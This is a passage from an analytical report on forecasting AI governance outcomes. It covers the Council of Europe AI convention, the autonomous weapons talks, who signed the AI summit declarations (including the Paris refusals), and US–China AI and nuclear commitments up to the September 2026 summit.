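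An even thinner Manifold market covered a US–China treaty on AI development with compliance verified by mechanisms built into chips. It stood at 34% for 2030 in May 2026, almost three times what Metaculus displayed for a US–China AI treaty a month later. The market accepts a non-binding text, which makes a Yes resolution easier, but it requires chip-based verification, which makes one harder. Only three people had traded, so the price deserves almost no weight.

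### The Council of Europe's convention

States have already negotiated one binding AI treaty. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union (EU). Its foreign ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024, as Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* reported. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, puts the negotiations at roughly two years, which is quick compared with most arms control treaties.

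The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and ten signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU, signed it that day. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026. Canada and Japan had signed in February 2025, Switzerland and Ukraine later in spring 2025, and Albania most recently, in June 2026. No EU member state had signed separately.

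Under the Council of Europe's treaty (2024), each party must make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. Governments must assess and reduce risks and, where appropriate, require tests before a system's first use. People significantly affected by an AI system must have access to enough information to contest its decisions and a way to complain. Each party must also set up independent oversight and report to the other parties within two years of joining. Governments must assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, though the treaty doesn't name any.

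These duties leave governments a lot of discretion. They apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU said it would apply the principles through its AI Act.

The exemptions matter more for forecasting limits on frontier AI. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a model far more capable than any on the market, and the treaty would mostly not apply to it until release. The treaty does not cap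 computing power or provide for inspections of data centres.

The convention also doesn't bind anyone yet. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. By 23 October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027, more than two years and eight months after its adoption. That is well past the median wait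 of 1.86 years in the sample of agreements described earlier.

Of the 21 signatories, 15 are Council of Europe members, and at least three of those must ratify for the convention to take effect. Several are small states, such as Andorra and San Marino, so the threshold could be reached without any large AI power. Covington's *International CoE Convention on AI* (2024) notes that the British government must lay the convention before Parliament for 21 sitting days before it can ratify. The law firm saw greater obstacles in federal countries such as the United States and thought some signatories would probably never ratify.

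Joining would be even harder for China. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the outside states that took part in drafting may sign, and China is not among the outside states listed in Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety*. Once the treaty is in force, the Council's Committee of Ministers may invite other countries to join, but every existing party has to agree. For this convention to produce a Yes on the US–China question, the treaty would have to enter into force, the US Senate would have to approve it, every party would have to accept China, and China would have to want to join. The chance of all this happening by 2030 should be very close to zero.

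Three sets of resolution criteria lead to different answers for this treaty. The first comes from a Manifold market on whether Canada would sign before 2026. Accrue, a site that tracks such markets, lists the market as resolved, with a final price of 99% and seven traders. The second is the Manifold watchdog market's test of legal force, and the third is Metaculus' test for the US–China treaty.

| Criteria | Result for the convention, October 2026 | Reason |
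|---|---|---|
| Canada signs before 2026 | Yes | Canada signed on 11 February 2025 |
| The treaty is in legal force | No | It had one of the five ratifications it needs |
| The US and China are both party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | No | The US has only signed and China has not joined |

The third criterion could cause a dispute even if China joined, because people could disagree about whether a treaty monitors AI development if it requires risk assessments but exempts most development before release. A question about whether "a binding AI treaty" exists would be more open to dispute. The Council of Europe (2026) calls its convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, which is true of its legal form. But a question writer who meant a treaty that imposes obligations on somebody would have to resolve the question as No.

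### Autonomous weapons

Negotiators in Geneva have also argued over whether rules for autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, should be legally binding. The talks are under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. This requirement had already prevented a deal in December 2021. In Fortune (2021), one observer urged the about 60 countries that favoured a ban to start separate talks where a few states could not overrule the majority.

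They stayed in Geneva, and the UN General Assembly and Secretary-General set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty. The journalist Goldberg, in *The UN has a rare shot at reducing the risks of AI*, wrote after two days of reporting at the UN that a binding treaty was "very much within reach". Electe's newsletter *The Treaty That Explains Everything* (2026), published seven months before the deadline, put the chance of meeting it at "realistically zero". Both views could be reasonable, since a treaty can be within reach and still miss a particular date, but the newsletter was right about 2026.

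The decisive conference ended early on 21 November 2026 after an all-night session. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russia objected to the rules of procedure, so the chair had to cancel some formal meetings. The 128 parties agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether they would be legally binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed for negotiations on a binding treaty within one year.

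News organisations described this outcome differently. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) took the word "collapse" from the Guardian, which stressed that the conference had failed to authorise talks on a binding treaty. AFP's report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), emphasised that talks would go ahead. Both descriptions are accurate. If a question asked whether states would "begin negotiating an autonomous weapons treaty" in 2026 and relied on news reports, it could reasonably be resolved as Yes or No, because the parties agreed to work towards an instrument that might or might not be a treaty. A careful question writer would rely on the wording of the mandate and say in advance whether a non-binding instrument counts.

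Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021), a question by the user crule, has been open since November 2021 and concerns whether the US will sign such a treaty before 2031. In December 2024 the median of 46 forecasters was 11%. The mean was 15.7% because some forecasts were much higher. By October 2025 the forecast had fallen to 5%. The passage of time alone would have lowered it only to about 10%, and only two forecasters had joined, so most of the fall probably came from people revising earlier forecasts.

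The November decision leaves enough time for the question to resolve Yes. If the parties finished on schedule in late 2028, the United States would have about two years to sign. The treaty's content is a bigger obstacle than time, because the consensus rule lets the United States block any text it dislikes. The US government could therefore probably accept any binding treaty that came out of Geneva, but such a treaty would be unlikely to prohibit much. If supporters of a ban moved to another forum, as states did over cluster munitions, the United States would probably stay out again. A US signature on a prohibition treaty is unlikely by either route, which fits a forecast near 5%.

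A Manifold market on the same subject, *A new international treaty on autonomous weapon systems by 2025-03-23?*, had far less to support its price. It required states with at least half of the world's population to sign a new treaty. In February 2025, weeks before the deadline, it stood at 29%, even though states had not agreed to negotiate a treaty. Only nine people had traded. One commenter pointed out how demanding the population rule was. China and India have about 1.4 billion people each out of 8 billion, so without them, states with more than three-quarters of the remaining population would have had to sign. No such treaty existed by the deadline, and 20 months later governments were still arguing over whether to negotiate one.

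### What forecasters said in 2023, and the treaty they proposed

The forecasts so far came from people who chose which questions to answer. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways for about 20 professional forecasters and experts on AI and AI policy. Will Aldred's report on the workshop for Metaculus gives median forecasts from an average of five or six people per question. Aldred describes the forecasts as having low to moderate resilience, meaning that new information or further discussion could easily change them.

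The organisers built four scenarios for 2030, which varied in how quickly AI advanced, how many actors were at the forefront, and how far companies and countries cooperated. In the scenario with a lasting pause, terrorists use a language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries with a mixture of real and fabricated material. The scandal causes resignations, suicides and an assassination, and the United States then leads the world towards a treaty that bans the largest training runs. China resists at first, but agrees because only members can buy the chips they need. The participants also imagined a version without a treaty, in which other countries contain China.

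This story is an illustration of how a treaty could come about, not a forecast that one will. Each detail makes it easier to picture but less likely. For example, it assumes that China is at least five years behind the best American language models, but by 2025 Chinese companies were releasing models that trailed by months. It also assumes that only four actors can build the most capable systems, which would keep the number of parties to any deal small. The workshop's own forecasts, however, gave a 51% or 68% chance, depending on policy towards AI hardware, that more than ten actors would be at the forefront in 2030. An actor counted if its training run used at least a tenth of the computing power used for the first transformative AI.

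The workshop defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster, or several within 30 days, that prompts a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Unlike the "risk awareness moment", this can be scored, because anyone can check whether such a statement exists. But the threshold is low, since a statement from one cabinet minister would be enough, and an event that meets it might not make a treaty more likely.

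Another group of forecasters went further and drafted a treaty. Tolga Bilge belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting team whose members estimated how particular government policies would affect AI risk, including a treaty to ban large training runs, dismantle large clusters of AI chips and help countries cooperate on safety. According to Manifund's *Forecasting Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, Bilge asked for $9,000 to improve the forecasts and the treaty, known as TAISC. One risk Bilge listed was that pushing for an early treaty would produce a weak one and make a strong one harder to get later. Marcus Abramovitch, who donated to the project, doubted how far forecasting can go in such areas "vs. just guessing and putting numbers on things".

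Samotsvety forecast the effects of a treaty if governments adopted one. Manifold's *(250M Subsidy) Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty* is about whether any country will ratify one by the end of 2030. Its creator expected negotiators to change the draft, so the market requires only three elements: a joint safety laboratory, an international commission, and a ban on large training runs outside the laboratory's control. A different treaty with all three would also count. At least one sovereign state must ratify the treaty and deposit its ratification document with the depositary, the body that keeps the treaty's official record. A signature isn't enough, but the treaty need not be in force.

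This market sets a strict legal test but requires very little participation. Ratification by Tuvalu alone could be enough for a Yes, even if the United States and China did nothing. The difficulty comes before ratification. A draft published online can't be ratified, so governments would first have to agree on a text that bans most large training runs and open it for signature. The Council of Europe's convention, which requires far less, was first ratified 20 months after it opened. At that pace, a TAISC treaty would have to open by about April 2029, though a small state that strongly supported it could ratify much sooner.

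The market's rule also gives an odd result for the Council of Europe's convention. Regardless of its content, the convention would have failed the test in October 2026, because only the EU had ratified it, and the EU isn't a sovereign state.

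## Questions on who signs a summit declaration

A summit declaration avoids most of the delays that make treaties hard to forecast. Nearly all signatures come within a day or two, on dates that the host announces months ahead. Officials settle most of the text before leaders arrive, and drafts sometimes leak. Signing is easy, since no ratification follows. The list of signatories usually appears within days.

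The surprises come from politics. A new government may reject a text that its predecessor would have signed readily. A government may refuse to sign over a single phrase, since a text with no legal effect contains little else to object to. It may also not reveal its decision until the last morning. All of this happened in Paris in February 2025.

### From The Hague to New Delhi

Governments have held two series of AI summits since 2023. One began with a meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, then moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The other, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has taken place in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña in Spain.

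| Summit | Date | US | UK | China | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague (military) | Feb 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over 50 countries |
| Bletchley Park | Nov 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, leaders' text | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, ministers' text | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | 27 countries and the EU |
| Seoul (military) | Sept 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Over 60 countries |
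| Paris | Feb 2025 | No | No | Yes | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| A Coruña (military) | Feb 2026 | No | Yes | No | 45 countries |
| New Delhi | Feb 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 86 countries and two organisations |

China has the most uneven record. It joined the Bletchley agreement, which the UK government (2023) called a world first. Six months later, at the AI summit in Seoul, it joined neither the leaders' declaration (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024) nor the ministerial statement (AI Seoul Summit, *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, 2024). It then signed the Paris declaration, which surprised some observers (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025).

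The United States endorsed a text at all four summits held while Joe Biden was president, but at only one of the three since Donald Trump returned to office. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that the United States and China both opted out at A Coruña on 5 February 2026. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration 16 days later, and an official release in The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists them alongside the UK. The A Coruña text concerned weapons, while the New Delhi text concerned economic growth, access to AI and voluntary cooperation. This suggests that a text's subject matters at least as much to a forecast as who is in power.

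Attending a summit is a poor predictor of signing its declaration. About a third of the countries at A Coruña endorsed its text on the day, and Waldersee's sources said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate. In Paris, 58 of the more than 100 countries represented signed, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

A government's decision at the previous summit is a more helpful guide to whether it will sign. Of the 27 countries that backed the Seoul ministers' statement, 21 (78%) also signed in Paris. The other six were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States, although news coverage concentrated on the UK and US. The list of signatories doesn't show why a country didn't sign, and some of the six may never have considered the text closely.

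### The refusal in Paris

The Paris text was titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". Its six priorities included widening access to AI, avoiding concentrated markets and making AI environmentally sustainable. Its modest practical steps were a platform to support AI in the public interest, an observatory for AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs. It hardly covered severe risks from advanced AI, which had been the main subject at Bletchley.

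The new US administration, then, had little reason to object to the declaration's substance. *Trump, DeepSeek in focus as nations gather at Paris AI summit* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Cyprus Mail, reported three days before the signing that new regulation was not on the agenda. The same story gave reasons to doubt that the US would sign. Since taking office on 20 January, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and started a second US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement.

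The wording was a bigger problem. In the week before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a full draft dated 30 January and judged that US officials were unlikely to sign it because it stressed diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, the Times reported on the summit's first day that the US had set three conditions: the statement must not refer to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The leaked draft met only the first, since it repeatedly cited UN initiatives and had "sustainable" in its title.

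France kept the leaked draft of the statement almost word for word. A rewrite would have been awkward after the evening of 6 February, because all EU member states had voted to endorse the statement by then, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry and that AI must stay free of ideological bias. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the declaration, and at first neither explained why, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). A source close to the organisers had expected the United States not to sign, according to PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025).

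CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* recounts that the United States reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The British government thought the statement did too little, saying it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Deleting a few words might have won over the United States, but it would not have met Britain's public objection.

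Some observers doubted that this was Britain's real reason. In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data said it was unclear whether Britain objected to anything in the text or wanted to stay on good terms with Trump. But a British government source told Reuters that the problem was specific wording that Britain had been unable to change.

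The dispute matters for forecasting because, if Britain follows the United States, a forecast for one should move with the forecast for the other. A year later at A Coruña, the United States refused to endorse a military AI text, but the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists Britain as an endorser. So Britain does not follow automatically. But the British government may have been more anxious to avoid a quarrel in February 2025, when Trump had been in office for only three weeks.

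### What a forecaster could have estimated before Paris

The probabilities below are a reconstruction, made after the summit from only what was public at each point. But knowing how the summit ended tends to pull such estimates towards the right answer.

**A month before.** On about 10 January there was no public draft, so a forecaster would have started with the record. A standard way to turn a short record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession,

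(s + 1)/(n + 2),

where n is the number of past occasions and s is the number of times the event happened. The rule avoids giving 100% to something merely because it has happened every time so far. The United States and the United Kingdom had each endorsed a text at all four earlier summits, which gives 5/6, or 83%. China had done so at two of the four, which gives 50%.

The American figure needed a large correction because Trump would be president by the time of the summit and had already taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement once. A forecaster might have thought the new administration was equally likely to keep or abandon Biden's approach to such declarations, with a 95% chance of signing if it kept the approach and a 25% chance if it abandoned it. The overall chance of signing would then be 60%.

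For Britain, which had founded the summit series, 95% would be reasonable if the United States signed and 85% if it refused, for an average of 91% (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.85). China's probability might go up a little, to 60%. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* (Dennis, Clifford and colleagues) listed Chinese engagement among its goals for the summit, but that is weak evidence that China would sign.

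The draft declaration was public by 8 February, in the week before the Paris AI summit. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing such a text would not be in the new US administration's interests, and that Britain should strongly consider declining if the US did. However, Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported on 4 February that negotiators were scaling back language on human rights, the environment and global governance, which could have made it easier for the US to sign. People involved told Reuters that a text with US and Chinese signatures would be "a big achievement", which suggests they did not expect one.

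A fair forecast that the United States would sign was perhaps 35%. If Britain's chance of signing after an American refusal had dropped to 70%, its overall chance was 79%. The forecast for China could rise to 80%, since negotiators were seeking its signature and the draft offered developing countries help with AI.

On the morning of 11 February, Reuters still described American willingness to sign as "in question", in a report carried by Business Recorder (2025), and said other countries might hold back too. International Intrigue's *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance* gave the same impression in its title. The Times had reported the American conditions for signing, and the known draft did not meet two of them. A reasonable forecast would have given the United States about a 15% chance of signing.

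Britain is harder to forecast. Shortly before 2 p.m., LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentioned earlier reports that the UK would not sign, without saying when they appeared. A forecaster who had seen those reports might have given Britain a 45% chance of signing if the United States refused, or 53% overall. A forecaster who had not seen them would have stayed above 70%.

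| Reconstructed forecast | US signs | UK signs | China signs | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month before | 60% | 91% | 60% | 0.45 |
| The week before | 35% | 79% | 80% | 0.26 |
| That morning | 15% | 53% | 90% | 0.10 |
| What happened | No | No | Yes | |

Even in the last week, a well-informed forecaster would have scored slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to all three questions. The question on Britain accounts for nearly four-fifths of the error. The American refusal was foreseeable once the draft leaked, and moving these estimates by ten points either way would not change that conclusion. The British refusal was hard to predict until the final hours.

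Treating the two countries' decisions as independent would have made the forecast even less accurate. With the figures for the week before, one country had a 65% chance of refusing, and the other had a 30% chance of refusing if the first did, so the chance that both would refuse was about 20%. Multiplying their separate chances of refusal, 65% and 21%, gives only 14%.

Specialists also found it hard to judge how quickly political priorities were shifting. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk and was in Paris, admits underestimating the speed.

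### What the platforms asked

There is no known forecasting platform question about who would sign the declarations in Paris or New Delhi, so the British refusal can't be counted as a forecasting error.

The nearest question is Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit*, on whether top institutions at the Bletchley summit would make "concrete and meaningful commitments" to advance AI safety. It had 43 forecasters and resolved No, although 28 countries and the EU had agreed a declaration. Metaculus displays no final probability for it. The result depended on what counts as meaningful, whereas a question about who signed can be resolved by checking the list of signatories.

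Counts of the Paris signatories vary, even though there is an official list. Tasioulas and colleagues give 57 states and bodies, CSIS gives 61, and the official list has 60 entries, two of which are not countries. A question on whether "more than 60" would sign could have resolved either way, depending on the source. According to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, participants in Paris also considered separate statements on labour and on military AI, and the United States and Britain signed none of them. The choice of text mattered more in Seoul, where India endorsed the ministers' statement but was not part of the leaders' declaration.

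A question's closing date can also affect how it resolves. Many people expected the New Delhi declaration on Friday 20 February 2026, but it came out late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). A market that closed on Friday night would have resolved No for every country. The list of signatories can also grow after a summit. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after New Delhi, raising the total from 88 to 91. For A Coruña, RSIS (2026), a school of international affairs in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements three weeks after the summit, and the Spanish list later reached 45. A well-written question would name one document, one official list and a date about a week after the summit.

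### Whether signatures lead to binding commitments

Sim's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* reported that some analysts in 2023 saw the Bletchley signatures as a sign that the United States and China could cooperate on AI despite their rivalry. But signing a declaration requires little of a country, so it is weak evidence that the country would accept more demanding commitments.

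Suppose 5% of governments would eventually accept binding limits on AI, and that these governments sign summit declarations 95% of the time while the others sign 80% of the time. A signature then raises the chance that a government would accept limits from 5% to only 5.9%, while a refusal lowers it to 1.3%, so a refusal is more informative in this example. The percentages are illustrative, and the actual record suggests that refusals are less informative than this.

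Britain and the United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, five months before they refused to sign the Paris statement. Britain was thus willing to sign a treaty but not a text without legal force. The United States changed presidents between the two decisions, yet the administration that refused in Paris endorsed a declaration in New Delhi a year later. Canada signed the convention and the Paris statement on the same day.

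Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) argues that the American endorsement suggests Washington may support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. That reading fits the autonomous weapons talks in November 2026, where the United States opposed binding rules.

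Governments have not always kept even the promises in their summit declarations. In Seoul they agreed to identify the level at which risks from frontier AI would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. Transformer noted that the Paris statement did not mention these thresholds or set a timetable for developing them. If signatories drop a voluntary task within nine months of agreeing to it, their signatures are weak evidence that they will accept a binding one.

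By the summer of 2026 the United States and China were gathering supporters for separate projects. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI growth in June. In July 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Founding an international organisation usually takes a treaty, so ratifications of that agreement will be better evidence for forecasting binding commitments than the list of countries that sign the next summit declaration.

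## Questions on US–China commitments, from nuclear launch to superintelligence

A published list of signatories can settle a question about a summit declaration, but meetings between the American and Chinese presidents rarely produce a text that both sides sign. Each government usually publishes its own account, and the accounts can differ on what the leaders agreed to. Forecasters therefore have to predict what each government will publish as well as what the leaders will agree to.

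### Whether only humans may order a nuclear strike

In November 2021 Metaculus opened four questions on whether nuclear-armed states would affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. All had to resolve by the start of 2024.

| State | Forecast displayed | Forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, in its next Nuclear Posture Review | 78% | 41 | Yes, on 27 October 2022 |
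| China | 1% | 78 | No |
| Russia | 1% | 79 | No |
| Any other nuclear-armed state | None | 77 | No |

The US question was easier to think about because the government was already writing its next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy. Forecasters mainly had to judge whether the review would include a sentence making the pledge. China and Russia would have had to volunteer the pledge, with no particular document to put it in.

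The American review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to begin or end nuclear use, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and disarmament. This commitment is broader than the one described in the question's title, because it covers the information that reaches the decision-maker as well as the decision. It is also looser, since a human in the loop might only approve what a machine recommends. Metaculus nevertheless resolved the question as Yes. The 22% chance of a No had to cover the risks that the review would skip the subject or that its wording would fall short.

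The 1% forecasts for China and Russia look more impressive than they are. They are the last forecasts before the deadline, when almost no time remained. Over its whole life, Metaculus' *By 2024, will China clearly and publicly affirm that decisions to authorize* (2021) earned the Community Prediction a baseline score of 80.1, and a steady forecast of about 13% would have earned the same. For Metaculus' *By 2024, will Russia clearly and publicly affirm that decisions to authorize*, the score was 81.3, equal to a steady 12%. (The question on other states, Metaculus' *By 2024, will a nuclear-armed state other than the US, Russia*, shows neither a final forecast nor a score.)

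The score also allows a guess at where the forecast on China started. If the hazard rate h is constant and the event never happens, the average baseline score over a question's life T is

100 × (1 − hT / (2 ln 2)).

The question was open for 2.14 years, so a score of 80.1 implies a rate of about 13% a year and an opening forecast of about 24%. The actual forecasts may have followed a different path, but the community clearly didn't put the chance of a Chinese pledge as low as 1% for most of those two years. Its peer scores of 16.3 on China and 19.9 on Russia, compared with 1.0 on the US–China treaty question for 2025, show that individual forecasters disagreed a good deal.

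### The pledge that came after the deadline

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House and the Chinese government both reported afterwards that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its statement, the White House also called for prudence in developing military AI. The two governments did not sign a joint document.

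The statement was a reversal for China. Two months earlier, at the Seoul summit on military AI, it had not joined a non-binding text committing countries to human control over nuclear weapons. GZERO Media (2024) reported at the time that, according to the White House, China had refused to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. A forecaster who relied on that refusal would have given a very low chance of a Chinese pledge by the end of the year. Xi was evidently willing to make a commitment directly to Biden that China had declined to make at a summit of a hundred countries.

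By then the Metaculus question had been closed for 321 days. Someone who expected in 2021 that China would eventually make this pledge was right, but the question still resolved No. An extra year would have changed the resolution from No to Yes, yet at a rate of 13% a year it would have raised the opening forecast only from 24% to 33%.

The Lima statement would more likely than not have met the criteria, since Metaculus had accepted "in the loop" from the United States. A strict reader could still have objected, because human control over a decision is weaker than a rule that only humans may make it.

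The statement left out most practical concerns. It did not define human control, and SIPRI notes that academics still debate what meaningful control would involve. It covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not early-warning systems or the software that selects targets. It also did not cover conventional weapons, where the United States prefers to speak of human "judgement", and it gave neither country a way to check on the other.

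### What forecasters expected inside nuclear command systems

Two years before Lima, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, worked with Metaculus on forecasts about AI and nuclear weapons. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes how IST imagined worst-case scenarios and worked back to the trends that would have to converge to cause them. The two organisations turned those trends into questions, mostly with deadlines about five years away. They put the questions to Metaculus' Pro Forecasters, whose records place them in the top 2% on the site, and published the median forecasts.

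| Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| US uses a neural network in nuclear command by 2028, and the public knows by 2038 | 20% |
| China does the same | 15% |
| Chinese military action in contested territory, with at least five deaths, before 2028 | 27% |
| US–China air or naval incident with military casualties, before 2028 | 19% |
| Chinese nuclear test by 2028 | 8% |
| China abandons its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, by 2028 | 5% |

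The forecasters also gave median dates of September 2025 for the United States and May 2026 for China to field armed naval vessels without crews. IST thought such vessels might show greater openness to AI in the armed forces. The project aimed more broadly to estimate how well confidence-building measures between the two countries would work, but none of these forecasts gives the odds of a pledge like the one in Lima.

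They do show how little that pledge restricts. To count, the neural network had to be essential to a task such as planning a missile's path, choosing targets or cleaning up a noisy signal, though an older system could check its output. A country could use AI in all these ways and still leave the final decision to a human, so a Yes on the first two questions in the table would be compatible with the Lima statement.

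Forecasters thought China more likely than the United States to adopt the technology, but their forecast for China is lower because they expected more secrecy there. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that the United States would install such a network and a 35% chance that the public would then find out, which multiplies to 21%. For China the figures were 70% and 15%, or 10.5%. Secrecy also affected the group's 8% forecast for a Chinese nuclear test, since forecasters generally thought a test more likely than public proof of one.

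Those figures also show why a pledge without verification is so hard to judge. Suppose nobody reports a neural network in China's nuclear command by 2038. On the same forecaster's numbers, the chance that China has one anyway is

(0.70 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.105) = 66%.

More than a decade of silence would lower the estimate only from 70% to 66%. Compliance with a promise about human control would probably be even harder to observe than a piece of software, because it depends on what officers do with a machine's advice in the few minutes before a launch.

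Even open fighting can be hard to classify. Wehsener and colleagues report that the forecasters debated at length how to count the deadly 2020 clash between Chinese and Indian troops in the Galwan Valley, because public information did not show exactly where it took place or whether China had crossed the line of control.

### The Washington summit of September 2026

Reuters first reported plans for an official US–China dialogue on AI on 21 July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that China was gaining an advantage in AI. Expectations were low by the time Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. Goddard (2026), in *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*, quoted a former Trump administration official who had told Politico that "There isn't a deal to be had on AI." Campbell was more hopeful about narrow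 cooperation.

There is no known market price for an AI agreement at the summit, so we cannot tell whether traders foresaw the result. The day before the visit, *Trump-Xi Meeting Prediction Market Odds At 2%* (Francis, 2026) reported a Polymarket price that a hurried reader could easily mistake for the chance of a deal. That price was for a contract about an endorsement concerning Taiwan and had no connection with AI.

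The result was modest. The White House released its account late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two texts side by side, and they are almost the same.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
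| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not a name for systems that outperform humans. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it. But the Chinese document recording the summit's results used "AI" throughout, as did the announcement in *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. A question on whether the countries would "adopt common terminology" could therefore have resolved either way.

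The difference in dates matters more for forecasting. "In November" gives the officials the whole month, while "by November" could mean before the month begins or before it ends. A question writer who copied the American phrase would have had to choose between those two deadlines.

Neither text explained how the channel would operate. Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using it, or what one side would tell the other. In mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that no public statement identified who would staff it or what would follow an alert. A question about whether the two governments had "agreed to create" a channel would have resolved Yes in September, but a question about whether the channel was working would have needed further evidence.

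The same gap appears in the military part of the summit. China's foreign ministry announced that the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, not that they had signed one, ABC News reported.

The former official's scepticism was right if a "deal" means limits on AI development and wrong if it means any official agreement about AI. The quotation doesn't make clear which was intended. Campbell's distinction between a sweeping agreement and narrow cooperation held up better, because it separated two outcomes that a single question about "an AI deal" would have combined.

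### Whether the dialogue met

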